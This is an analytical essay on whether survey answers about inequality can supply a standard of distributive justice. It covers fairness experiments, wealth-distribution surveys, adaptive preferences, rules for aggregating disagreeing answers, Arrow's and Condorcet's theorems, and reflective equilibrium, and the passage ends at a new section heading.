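A utilitarian could not choose in both ways either, as Almås and colleagues point out, because she gives no moral weight to where a gap came from. To describe their observers, they use a formula with a separate term for what a person considers fair. Let y be the share of the money that goes to the worker who started with nothing, m the share the observer thinks that worker ought to get, c the cost of redistribution, and β the importance of fairness to her. Her satisfaction is

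V = −(β/2) × (y − m)² − c × y

and, as long as the result is not negative, she is most satisfied when

y = m − c/β

If redistribution is free, a person dividing earnings between two workers gives the worker with less exactly m, the share she thinks fair. For an egalitarian, m is always one half, and for a libertarian it is always zero. For a meritocrat, m is one half after a lottery and less than that when the other worker produced more. Atkinson's formula has no m, so it allows people to differ in how much they would pay for equality but not in whether they want it.

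*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) discusses a remedy, measuring how far incomes are from a fair distribution instead of an equal one. This requires deciding which distribution is fair, and the public disagrees about that. None of the three views of fairness has a majority in either the United States or Norway.

People who agree that merit should count may still disagree about what merit is. Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, found that observers' judgments of merit depend on why one person performed better than another. Talent is a particularly awkward case because nobody chooses to be born with it. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) summarises research in which Americans accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about how much control people have over each.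 Bartling and colleagues, who did the research, suggest that people think a person owns what her talent produces once she has acted on it. A government that wanted to follow this view would have to know how much of a surgeon's salary came from talent she had used and how much came from good fortune, which it could not learn from her income alone.

### An ideal distribution of wealth

Surveys about whole countries usually leave these reasons out. In the best-known one, *Building a Better America*, Norton and Ariely asked 5,522 Americans in December 2005 how the country's wealth ought to be distributed. Respondents first chose between unlabelled pie charts showing how much each fifth of a population owned. They chose behind a veil of ignorance, as if they had an equal chance of ending up anywhere in the distribution. About 92% preferred a chart the researchers called Sweden to one showing the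 actual distribution in the United States.

Norton and Ariely based the "Sweden" chart on Swedish incomes because Swedish wealth is itself extremely concentrated at the top and would have given less of a contrast. So the 92% who picked that chart were not choosing Sweden's distribution of wealth. They may also have been thinking of their own financial security, since anyone placed at random in the American distribution had a two-in-five chance of being among people who together owned 0.3% of the wealth.

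Respondents then divided America's wealth among the five groups without the veil of ignorance, once as they thought it was and once as they thought it should be. They estimated that the richest fifth owned 59% and said it should own 32%. It actually owned about 84%. George W. Bush voters and John Kerry voters both wanted less inequality than they thought the country had, and so did rich and poor respondents. Norton and Ariely suggest that Americans may share a "normative" standard for wealth, but they use the word descriptively, to mean that respondents agree on an ideal, not that this ideal is the best policy.

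The 32% ideal is surprisingly demanding, because it is more equal than a country in which people differ only in age. In such a country, everybody earns the same, saves at the same steady rate until retirement, and then spends the savings at a steady rate until death. If savings earn no interest and there are equal numbers of people at every age, wealth is spread evenly between nothing and the maximum, and the richest fifth owns 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of it. Some respondents may want more equality than that, but it seems more likely that few of them thought about age. The instructions may also have pulled their answers towards equality, since one of the two examples gave 20% of the wealth to each group.

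Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom interpreted this research differently in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017). They noticed that Norton and Ariely's respondents did not ask for perfect equality, and argued that people object to unfairness rather than inequality. They think laboratory participants divide money equally because the experimenter has given nobody a claim to more. Bloom makes the same case in *People Don’t Actually Want Equality. They Want Fairness*, using experiments on children. In one, children had to divide five erasers between two boys who had cleaned their room, and most would rather throw the fifth away than give one boy more. But if one boy had done more work, they were happy to give him the extra eraser.

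The luck and merit experiments largely support Starmans and colleagues, but more than a third of Norwegians split the money equally even when one worker had been more productive. And a respondent may want the richest fifth to own 32% for reasons other than fairness, such as a belief that some inequality makes people work harder or that complete equality is impossible.

The philosopher Chris Bertram objects to the contrast. In *The poverty of psychology* (2017), he says that hardly anyone in political philosophy thinks inequalities of money matter fundamentally, and that many egalitarians believe equality *requires* unequal outcomes when these result from choice. In the comments below his post, he gives the example of unusually unpleasant work, which may call for higher pay as compensation. Someone who approves of that extra pay wants wages to differ so that the workers are equally well off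 overall.

He is right that the psychologists have not refuted egalitarianism, but both his argument and theirs count against using income data as a standard. If people care about effort, unpleasantness and choice, neither e nor an ideal share for the richest fifth describes what they want, whether one calls it fairness or equality.

### When people have the facts wrong

Norton and Ariely's respondents wanted to cut the richest fifth's share by 27 percentage points, from the 59% they believed it to be to 32%. A cut of that size would lower the true share from 84% to 57%, about where respondents thought it already was. Reaching their ideal would take a cut of 52 points, nearly twice as large. The survey doesn't show which cut they would choose if they knew the true share.

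People with the same ideal can appear to disagree. The economist Andreas Kuhn compared East and West Germans using survey questions about what people in various jobs earn and should earn. He found that the two groups wanted about the same amount of inequality but had different beliefs about how much existed. East Germans also supported redistribution more. Someone who saw only their opinions about redistribution might conclude that the two groups had quite different ideals.

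Beliefs about what causes inequality matter as much as beliefs about how large it is. Two meritocrats who agree that pay should follow effort will disagree about raising taxes on the rich if one thinks the rich worked for their money and the other thinks most of them inherited it. In the 60-country study, people who thought the rich had got ahead through luck or family background wanted more redistribution than people who credited hard work. On average, people around the world think luck plays a larger part than merit in creating inequality. Almås and colleagues also see signs of a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about the causes.

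If the first meritocrat is wrong about where wealth comes from, a government that follows her opinion on taxes will act against her own principle. This seems to be a reason to ask people for their principles and leave the facts to researchers. But Andersson and colleagues found that many people drop their principles when they see what follows from them, and researchers cannot settle all of the facts. For example, how much of a salary is due to luck depends partly on whether talent counts as luck, which statistics cannot determine.

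Giving people better information does not reliably change their opinions about policy either. Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva gave thousands of Americans interactive information about income inequality, including where their own household stood in the distribution (*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, 2015). People became more concerned about inequality, but their support for most policies changed little. The exception was the estate tax, for which support roughly doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

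Distrust of government explains part of this. The result for inheritances suggests another reason. The fact about the inheritance tax concerned who would pay for the remedy, while the other facts concerned the size of the problem. Many people had probably opposed the inheritance tax because they thought it would fall on ordinary families. A person who opposes an income tax because she thinks it takes what others have earned has no reason to change her mind when she learns that the gap is larger than she thought.

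### Getting used to inequality

Correcting people's beliefs about inequality may also change what they consider fair. The political scientist Kris-Stella Trump reported four experiments on this in *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences*. Some participants experienced inequality during the experiment, and others read about the size of income differences in their country. People who perceived larger differences thought larger differences were legitimate. Trump attributes this partly to system justification, people's wish to see their society as fair.

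This does not contradict Kuziemko and colleagues. Suppose a woman thinks that executives earn ten times as much as their workers and that five times would be fair. She learns that the true figure is thirty, and now thinks that ten would be fair. She accepts twice as large a gap as before, but she is also more worried, because the excess over what she thinks is fair has grown from five times a worker's pay to twenty.

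Trump's participants may have given larger numbers only because they had just seen larger numbers. That would undermine using their answers as a standard at least as much as system justification would. A more serious limitation is that an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show how decades in an unequal country affect people.

Comparisons between countries cover longer periods, but they cannot separate cause from effect. In the 60-country experiment, observers from more unequal societies left more inequality in place, and Almås and colleagues found the same pattern across regions. The Moral Machine's users likewise favoured high-status characters more in countries with unequal incomes. Tungodden and his colleagues cannot say whether inequality leads people to accept it or whether acceptance sustains inequality. If people's views came first, and they voted for the society they wanted,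 it would not be circular to ask them about inequality.

Children may learn these views early. In a follow-up experiment, adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to even out rewards between two children. Science Norway reports that Chinese adults accepted a gap caused by luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as one between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* suggests that children learn from such decisions which inequalities are acceptable. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what the children came to believe.

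People also tend to explain inequality by how individuals behave and take for granted the system they live in, according to *The Political Psychology of Economic Inequality*. Observers in the merit experiment may have overlooked the payment rule in a similar way. The workers' productivity determined who came first, but the researchers decided that first place would pay $6 and second place nothing. Most observers left at least part of that gap in place, although they did not know whether the better worker had done twice as much or barely more.

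If people judge inequality by what they are used to, a standard based on their answers will partly reflect the conditions it is supposed to judge. Suppose, for example, that people everywhere think the ratio of the highest salary to the lowest should be 2 plus half the current ratio. In a country where the ratio is 20, they will say that 12 is fair. In a country where it is 6, they will say 5. Both populations judge in the same way, but the first gets a standard more than twice as lenient because its country has been more unequal.

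The example also shows that a standard based on public preferences need not match the status quo. Both countries would still have to reduce inequality, and if they did so and repeated the survey every generation, both would approach a ratio of 4. But a government normally carries out only one survey, and the first country would then stop at 12. It is also unknown how strongly existing inequality affects people's preferences in reality. If people adjusted almost completely to the inequality they saw, they would approve of nearly any distribution.

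### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with people who ask for too little. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by getting used to the conditions she lives in. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the measure of justice when their circumstances may have shaped those wants. He thought that a person who deliberately trains herself to want less is in a different position because she controls the change.

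In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows were badly deprived. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from these answers that people who have learned to expect little may not report deprivation that others can plainly see.

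Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in southern India. Women there carried bricks for less pay than men and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. If a researcher had asked her what women at the kiln should earn, she might have named her current wage. The pay gap would then have counted as acceptable under a standard based on her answer, even though living with that gap had shaped the answer.

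Critics reply that it is paternalistic to dismiss such preferences. In 2002, the philosopher Uma Narayan argued that veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi are not dupes, because they can describe what they lose and gain by veiling and they make the best bargain available. Jayamma's silence may have been a bargain too, since she could have lost her job by complaining. If so, she had not adapted her preferences, and a researcher who discounted her views as adaptive would have misunderstood them.

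The charge of paternalism is strongest when someone overrides a woman's decisions about her own life for her own good. It is weaker against a researcher who refuses to set everyone's wages by Jayamma's answer, because the other women at the kiln would have to live on those wages too. But it would be hard to defend discounting the answers of the poor while counting those of the rich, who have also got used to their position and may have adapted to having more than they should.

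People in more equal societies also adapt their views to the society they live in. Norwegians presumably learned their dislike of lucky gains by growing up in Norway, so a researcher who dismisses Chinese observers' acceptance of such gains as a product of their society would have to dismiss the Norwegians' answers too. The origin of a view does not show that it is mistaken. To discount only the Chinese answers, the researcher needs a separate reason to think that the lottery winner ought to share.

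Nussbaum discounts preferences that conflict with certain basic capabilities, such as the ability to live in good health and to work on equal terms with others, because she argues that everyone is entitled to them. She leaves people free not to use these capabilities, which answers part of the charge of paternalism. But a government that sorted survey answers this way would take its standard mainly from her argument about what people are owed, and only secondarily from the survey.

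## Combining the answers of people who disagree

A government that discounts nobody's answers still has to combine them into one standard, and people may go on disagreeing after careful thought. Suppose that in some country 40% of people have an e of 0, 35% have an e of 1 and 25% have an e of 3. The government is considering the transfer from the Finnish questionnaire, which takes money from someone with 3,300 euros a month and gives whatever does not leak away to someone with 800. It has to decide how much of every 100 euros must arrive for the transfer to be justified.

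People with an e of 0 say all of it, people with an e of 1 say 24 euros, and people with an e of 3 say 1.40 euros. The table shows five ways to combine these answers.

| Rule | Result | Euros per 100 that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most common e | 0 | 100 |
| Average the amounts people require | 49 euros | 49 |
| Take the median e | 1 | 24 |
| Average the values of e | 1.1 | 21 |
| Average the weights | 19.4 | 5 |

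The last row averages the distributional weights. The three groups value the poorer person's euro at 1, 4.1 and 70 times the richer person's. The average across the population is 19.4, so by this measure the transfer counts as an improvement if about 5 of every 100 euros arrive. Nearly all of that average comes from the quarter of the population with an e of 3. If 10 of every 100 euros arrived, the transfer would still count as an improvement, even though 75% of people would oppose it.

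Averaging the amounts people require gives a figure nearly ten times as high from the same opinions. Someone who says that a poor person's euro is worth 70 of a rich person's has also said that a rich person's euro is worth a seventieth of a poor person's. The first kind of number averages 19.4 and the second averages 0.49, which means that 49 of every 100 euros taken from the rich have to reach the poor. The public has expressed no opinion about whose euro should be the unit, so it would be odd for that choice to decide the policy. The median e and the mean e avoid this problem because they are the same whichever unit a researcher picks.

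A majority vote gives the same result as the median here. If 30 euros arrive, 60% of people support the transfer, and if 20 arrive, 25% do. Majority support begins at 24 euros.

### Whether the median voter should decide

The choice between median and mean also matters for Layard and Oparina's estimates of e for life satisfaction, where the median was 0.48 and the mean 0.62. If lifting someone from 2 to 3 is worth 100, then lifting someone from 9 to 10 is worth about 49 using the median and about 39 using the mean. Suppose one policy lifts 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another lifts 2,300 people from 9 to 10. The second policy is better if we use the median, but the first is better if we use the mean.

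The ratings themselves differ much less. For the step from 9 to 10, the median rating was 49 and the mean was 46. Fitting the formula to the seven mean ratings gives an e of about 0.46, slightly below the median estimate. The figure of 0.62 is higher because it comes from averaging the logarithms of people's ratings, which gives low ratings extra influence. If one person rates a step at 80 and another at 5, the ordinary average is 42.5, but averaging the logarithms gives 20. So most of the gap between 49 and 39 comes from the technical choice of whether to take logarithms before or after averaging, and only a little comes from the choice between the median and the mean.

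The rule for combining answers also affects how much age groups seem to disagree. The median e falls from 0.55 among people under 35 to 0.36 among people 55 and over, while the mean falls only from 0.67 to 0.61.

Layard and Oparina say they focus on medians "for ethical and political reasons", but the only reason they spell out is an appeal to the median voter. In a majority vote on a single number, the median voter's choice beats every alternative, provided that people prefer numbers closer to their own. But Layard and Oparina get 0.48 by fitting one curve to everybody's ratings at once, so it is not the e of any median voter. The median ratings for different steps may also come from different people. If three people rate two steps at 90 and 50, 60 and 60, and 50 and 10, the medians are 60 and 50, a pair of ratings that none of them gave. And even when the median voter's choice would win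 a vote, whether it ought to win depends on whether majorities have authority over such questions.

A better reason for using the median is that respondents gain nothing by exaggerating, because it matters only which side of the median their answers fall on. With a mean, a respondent who wants more help for the unhappy can pull the result her way by rating the top step at 1 instead of the 40 she believes. According to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician similarly complained that an average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. In 1907 Galton proposed that juries use the median to estimate damages and that councils use it to decide on grants.

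But people with unusual views about justice may have good reasons for them. In the invented country, the quarter of the population with an e of 3 could raise it to 5 or lower it to 1.1 without changing the median. That is reassuring if their answers are mistaken or tactical. But if they have noticed something about poverty that other people overlook, the median does not reflect how much they think it matters.

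### What Arrow's theorem does and does not show

The median works in the invented country because everyone's view is a point on a single scale. In the earlier example, two people have incomes of $10,000 and $40,000, $15,000 and $32,000, or $20,000 and $21,000. People with an e of 0 rank the three distributions in that order, from best to worst. People with an e of 1 put the middle one first, people with an e of 3 put the near-equal one first, and both groups put the most unequal one last. In pairwise votes, the middle distribution beats the most unequal one by 60 to 40 and the near-equal one by 75 to 25. But if people only name their favourite, the most unequal distribution wins with 40%.

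Now suppose the country has three groups of equal size. The first ranks the most unequal distribution first, the middle one second and the near-equal one last. The second ranks the middle one first, the near-equal one second and the most unequal one last. The third ranks the near-equal one first, the most unequal one second and the middle one last, perhaps because its members think people should either share incomes or leave them alone. Two-thirds of the country then prefer the most unequal distribution to the middle one, two-thirds prefer the middle one to the near-equal one, and two-thirds prefer the near-equal one to the most unequal one. So whichever distribution the government picks, a majority would prefer another.

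No value of e describes the views of anyone in the third group, because no value ranks the middle distribution last. Most people care about why incomes differ, so their views may not fit on one scale.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only rule with such problems. His theorem is the best-known result in social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of collective decision procedures. Suppose a rule takes each person's ranking of three or more options and always produces a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow showed that it cannot meet all of these conditions:

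- it works whatever rankings people have
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person's preferences always prevail.

Counting favourites, for example, violates the third condition. In the invented country, the most unequal distribution wins with 40%. But if the government withdraws the near-equal distribution, which came last, the middle one wins with 60%.

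The theorem rules out a perfect rule of this kind, but the public may still have a view, and some rules may still be better than others. One way round the theorem is to give up the first condition, since people's actual rankings may not be the ones that cause trouble. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) studied voting rules that machines could use to settle moral dilemmas. They proved that if majority preferences never go round in a circle, many well-known voting rules pick the same option. As they point out, this helps a designer who has to justify a machine's decisions. But the machine applies the rule to a statistical model of people's preferences, so the designer also has to check that the model has not hidden real disagreement.

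A researcher can also avoid the theorem by using more than rankings. If she knows how much better off each option would make each person, and can compare these amounts between people, she can add them up or apply Atkinson's formula. Layard and Oparina cite Arrow for this requirement and assume that life satisfaction meets it. Their assumption concerns the people whom a policy would help, but combining the *respondents'* ratings also requires one person's 50 to mean the same as another's. Layard and Oparina try to ensure this by fixing the step from 2 to 3 at 100 for everybody, which is again a choice of unit. If they had fixed the top step at 100 and asked about the bottom one, a person who now rates the top step at 5 would have had to answer 2,000 to express the same view, and the mean would have changed a great deal.

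Arrow's conditions also concern how a group reaches its ranking, not whether the ranking is just. A dictator could rank distributions justly, and even a rule that met every condition could produce an unjust ranking if the people using it had unjust preferences.

### Adding or multiplying

Perhaps the public could choose the rule too. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to judge proposals from a local health department. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts, for example by making medical visits cheaper, and participants chose the "best compromise". One rule is to add the three groups' benefits and pick the largest sum. Another, which economists associate with John Nash's theory of bargaining, is to multiply them and pick the largest product. Adding corresponds to Atkinson's formula at e = 0, and multiplying gives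 the same ranking as the formula at e = 1, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

A proposal that saves two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1 has a larger sum of savings than one that saves every group $51 (203 against 153), but a much smaller product (10,201 against 132,651). When the two rules favoured different proposals, 116 of 216 answers chose the one with the largest product, 37 chose the one with the largest sum, and the rest chose a third proposal that neither rule recommended.

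Other participants saw charts. In one type of chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the greatest area, which should have made people favor the sum, but support for the product rose to 165 of 216. The charts also seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules led to the same proposal, only 42% of answers without charts matched it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

This is good evidence that people don't like simply adding up benefits, but weaker evidence that they want to multiply them. The benefits in these scenarios were always 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules favour different proposals only when one proposal gives 51 to every group and the other gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third. In that case, anyone who likes equal shares, looks only at the worst-off group, or has an e above about 0.47 would choose the same proposal as someone who multiplies. Moore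 and colleagues found the same trend with randomly drawn benefits. They also report that participants preferred the product to the worst-off rule and to most versions of a sum with a penalty for inequality, although some of those versions never favoured a different proposal from the product.

The product has an advantage over the sum when nobody knows how to compare benefits between groups. Measuring one group's benefits in cents and the others' in dollars makes that group's numbers a hundred times as large, which can change which proposal has the largest sum but not which has the largest product. But the product depends on the starting point. Suppose each group already had 100 units of the same benefit, and we multiplied the totals instead of the gains. The equal proposal would then score 151 × 151 × 151, or about 3.4 million, and the unequal one 201 × 201 × 101, or about 4.1 million, so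 the unequal proposal would have the larger product as well as the larger sum. Moore and colleagues count gains from zero. A government that did the same would be ignoring what people already have, which is hard to defend if one group starts out much poorer.

The choice of rule may matter less often than these examples suggest. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgments. The rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday dilemmas. Moore and colleagues describe these figures as rough, because the frequency depends heavily on how one turns the data into numbers. When the benefits were random, the rules disagreed 17% of the time.

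Even a clear survey result would not let public preferences alone settle what ought to be done. A researcher who reports that 116 answers beat 37 has counted each answer once and favoured the larger number. Someone who thought that strongly held views should count for more could reject that method, and another survey would raise the same question about how to count the answers.

### Whose answers count

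Before combining answers, a researcher has to decide which ones to include. The table shows how much value Layard and Oparina's estimates imply for lifting someone from 9 to 10, if lifting someone from 2 to 3 is valued at 100. It gives one figure for all respondents and another for the 27% who fully understood the question.

| Respondents | Using medians | Using means |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49 | 39 |
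| Those to whom the question made complete sense | 40 | 23 |

A government that averaged only the clearest answers would give the happiest people's gains less than half the weight they get in the headline result. It could argue that people who don't understand a question haven't answered it, but it would be relying on about a quarter of the sample, in which graduates are overrepresented.

Some philosophers and economists would also exclude answers because of what people want. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. A government that adds up everybody's satisfaction may have to conclude that it should remove the minority. R. M. Hare replied that nobody's hatred is in reality intense enough to outweigh the suffering this would cause. Chang (2000) answers in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that,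 however mild the hatred, a large enough majority will outweigh that suffering. A government that follows the median needs only a bare majority, because the median ignores intensity. 51 people with a mild prejudice would outvote 49 people whom acting on that prejudice would ruin.

Harsanyi would leave out preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". According to Chang, he reasons that people's moral obligations to each other rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences have no claim to be counted.

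This filter is harder to apply to inequality than to sadism. Many of Amiel and Cowell's students denied that a society becomes better off when one person gets richer and nobody gets poorer. Harsanyi would discard their answers if they were envious, but he would have no reason to if they thought that a wider gap harms the poor. Both motives produce the same answer on a questionnaire. In the invented country, suppose that everyone with an e of 3 resents the rich, although the survey did not ask about motives. Without them, 40 of the remaining 75 people have an e of 0, so the median falls from 1 to 0 and the transfer has to deliver all 100 euros instead of 24.

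Harsanyi also wanted to correct for ignorance. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a useless drug because he thinks it is the best one. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts, is for the drug that works. Harsanyi thinks ethics should count informed preferences, but he admits that observers with different information will disagree about what people's informed preferences are. This disagreement is seldom a serious problem when the choice is between drugs, but it is when preferences depend on beliefs about where wealth comes from.

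### Preferences about other people's shares

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets herself, from external preferences, about what others get. A white applicant may support a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting external preferences is double counting, because black applicants would lose out both because others want the same places and because of how others regard them. He would exclude kind external preferences too, since a person's share should not depend on how many people wish her well.

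Excluding preferences about what other people should get would discard nearly all the research on inequality. Experimenters use outside observers specifically to remove personal preferences, which leaves only preferences about what others should get.

Dworkin's objection, however, applies only if the government treats these preferences as wants to satisfy. Suppose an observer would split $6 equally between two workers. If the government counts her pleasure in seeing them equal as a benefit, alongside the workers' own interest in the money, it lets a bystander's feelings affect what they get. If it consults her as it might consult a juror, it uses her judgment about what the workers' interests require, without double counting. Layard and Oparina use people's ratings in this second way, to weight other people's gains, and do not add in the respondents' satisfaction at seeing those gains.

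The charge of double counting is also disputed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences is a kind of *under*counting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Dworkin that a government should not impose such preferences on others, but thinks the phrase "double counting" assumes what it is supposed to prove. Counting the preferences looks like a mistake only if one has already decided that they should not count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

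His fuller argument is that a utilitarian counts everyone's preferences equally, and so cannot stay neutral towards a Nazi's preference that some people's preferences should count for less. Chang points out that this reasoning goes too far, because it would make a utilitarian ignore every preference that comes from a rival moral theory, including Rawls's. In a survey about e, she would have to throw out the answers of anyone who gives priority to the worse off for its own sake, which would leave only answers that already agree with her.

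### Whether a filter needs a moral premise

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this sort of filtering "laundering". In *Laundering preferences* (1995), he argues that philosophers are too quick to turn to rights when they meet perverse preferences, and should first see whether they can clean the preferences up.

But a survey can't show which preferences are dirty. It may reveal that envy motivates a tenth of respondents, but the rule that envy should not count is a moral claim. Asking respondents whether envy should count would not help, since the researcher would have to decide whether the envious may answer. Harsanyi concedes the general point in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, where he writes that rational argument can establish only conditional instructions. It can establish what people should do if they want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would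 approve, but not that they must want to.

Goodin has a good reply, which Chang develops. The usual reason for adding up people's preferences is that everyone's interests deserve equal concern. A government that accepts this reason already has grounds to reject a preference that some people should count for less. It can therefore filter out such preferences without adding a second premise to the one that made the survey relevant.

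This reply seems right for preferences that deny other people's equal standing. If most respondents said that a year of healthy life matters half as much when a refugee gains it, a government that consulted them out of equal concern could not adopt their answer. The reply is less convincing about envy, since an envious person may accept that the rich count as much as she does. It also does not help the government choose between an e of 0.48 and an e of 3.5. A filter based on equal concern would admit both Harsanyi's and Rawls's answers to the survey, and the government would still have to decide how to combine them.

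## Whether public opinion is evidence of what is just

A government could also treat survey answers as judgements about justice that may be right or wrong, rather than as wants to satisfy or votes to count. It would then need a reason to think that a majority is more likely to be right than the philosopher or official who would otherwise choose the standard.

### When a majority is more reliable than one person

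The French mathematician Condorcet offered such a reason in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If n people (an odd number) answer independently, and each has the same chance p of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), for every k above n/2

where k is the number of people who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If 1,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such people, the figure is about 98%.

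But if each of the 1,001 people is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time, and surveying more people makes it even less likely to be right. So the theorem helps only someone who already knows that people judge justice better than chance. A researcher can check people's past answers to factual questions against the facts, but she can check their answers to questions of justice only against other judgements about justice.

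The theorem also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose a researcher can word a question in two ways and is equally likely to use either. People are right 60% of the time with one wording and 42% with the other, so each person is still right 51% of the time on average. But if all 1,001 people see the same wording, the majority is almost always right with the first and almost always wrong with the second. The majority is therefore right only half the time, slightly less often than one person would be, and asking a million people would not help.

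A shared upbringing, a shared interest or the habit of living with inequality can lead people to agree whether or not they are right, just as a shared wording can. Anyone who uses public agreement as evidence of what is just has to show that no common bias would have produced it anyway.

### Whose judgements count in reflective equilibrium

Most philosophers who treat moral judgements as evidence use reflective equilibrium rather than counting how many people share a judgement. Suppose a woman believes that nobody deserves extra pay for inborn talents, but also that a gifted surgeon deserves her high salary. Unless she can find a relevant difference, she has to give up the belief she is less sure of. She keeps revising her beliefs in this way until her principles and her judgements about cases support each other. Much like observations in science, these judgements can count against a principle,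 but a principle that fits many of them can also be a reason to doubt one that doesn't fit.

John Rawls, who introduced the method into ethics, gave different answers about whose judgements to use, which Baderin (2017) traces in *Reflective equilibrium*. In 1951 Rawls wanted to use the considered judgements of many competent judges, which he thought a better guide than any one individual's. In *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count". Most philosophers have followed the book and work from their own judgements.

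But authors and readers of such books tend to be alike. The economists Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert argued in 2012 for including the judgements of the wider public, and Schokkaert and Tarroux make the same case when they warn about the intuitions of well-paid professors. Because such professors tend to be alike, agreement among twenty of them may be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one.

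The political philosopher David Miller, in *Doing Political Philosophy* (2022), adds that philosophers share a political outlook. In 1999, 80% of American philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18% of the American public. He also suspects that philosophers adjust their supposedly untheoretical judgements to suit their theories. Most people think that people often deserve more if they contribute more, but few political philosophers give desert a basic role in justice. Miller suggests that many had already decided, on metaphysical grounds, that nobody is responsible for her actions in the way that desert requires. If so, their judgements about desert cannot serve as an independent test of their theories, even if they are right about responsibility.

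Philosophers may still be right where they differ from the public, since they have usually thought about the question for longer. But a theory that fits only philosophers' judgements has passed an easy test.

### Miller's case for starting from popular belief

Miller wants to find the principles behind people's answers to questions about justice and organise them into a consistent theory. He does not propose to settle those questions with an opinion poll. He accepts that people get facts wrong, answer differently depending on how questions are worded, and grow used to what they have.

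In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), David Miller argued that the right principle depends on how people are related. In a close community such as a family, justice means giving people what they need, while people who cooperate for mutual advantage should each get what they deserve. When he compared this theory with experiments, people's views varied with the type of group, as he had predicted. But when participants divided money according to performance, they also leaned towards equal shares, which he had not predicted. He counted this finding against his theory and changed it to allow for equality as a convenient default when nobody knows who deserves what.

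*Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues 2018) is an exchange between Miller and four critics about what role popular belief is supposed to play. Popular belief might be evidence of what is just, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Or it might *constitute* justice, so that a principle is just because people believe in it after correcting their errors. Baderin thinks Miller holds the second view, and asks what Miller could say about a society where nearly everyone approves of slavery.

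He could answer that their approval rests on prejudice and does not count. But Baderin uses an argument by the philosopher David Enoch to show why this answer is not available to him. People check the batteries of a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If showing four o'clock made it four o'clock, a watch could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to check its batteries. Similarly, it is hard to see why anyone would discard prejudiced opinions unless opinions can be wrong about justice.

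The political theorist Adam Swift (1999), in *Public Opinion and Political Philosophy*, also denies that popular opinion could constitute justice in any strong sense. He thinks public opinion affects whether a policy is legitimate and feasible. A survey can show that voters would reject an inheritance tax, but not that the tax is unjust.

Miller uses inheritance to show that a theory built on popular beliefs could still be radical. Most people believe in equality of opportunity, and most also believe that parents may leave their wealth to their children. These beliefs conflict, because an inheritance buys opportunities that other people's children don't have. A theorist could restrict inheritance, settle for a weaker idea of equal opportunity, or give every young adult some capital to compensate. Each solution is based partly on what people already believe, but they would have to accept something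 they now reject.

But popular belief does not determine which of the three to choose, so the theorist has to decide. It is also unclear whether people's principles are more fundamental than their opinions about policy. Baderin describes British workshops in which participants opposed inheritance tax because it takes money from people who have worked hard for it. When someone pointed out that the heirs had not worked for it, participants defended the same position with a new reason, that the *family* deserved the money.

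Miller replies, in his exchange with Baderin and colleagues, that he is trying to work out what people would think if they were consistent, rather than map what they actually think. He says they would have reason to accept the result even if many never did. This is a fair description of what a theorist can offer, but it also means that much of the support for the result comes from the theorist's reasoning, since equally consistent people could resolve the conflict over inheritance in opposite ways.

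Baderin would instead have the public supply judgements about particular cases, while philosophers supply the principles and reconcile the two. Ordinary people are useful because they have no theory to protect. This seems sensible, but it makes the choice of question important. In an experiment by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, people denied in general terms that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, which is the answer Miller's method would start from. When people read about particular individuals who performed differently only because of their talents, they tended to say that the more talented deserved more, and Baderin's method would start from that answer.

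### A collective version for making policy

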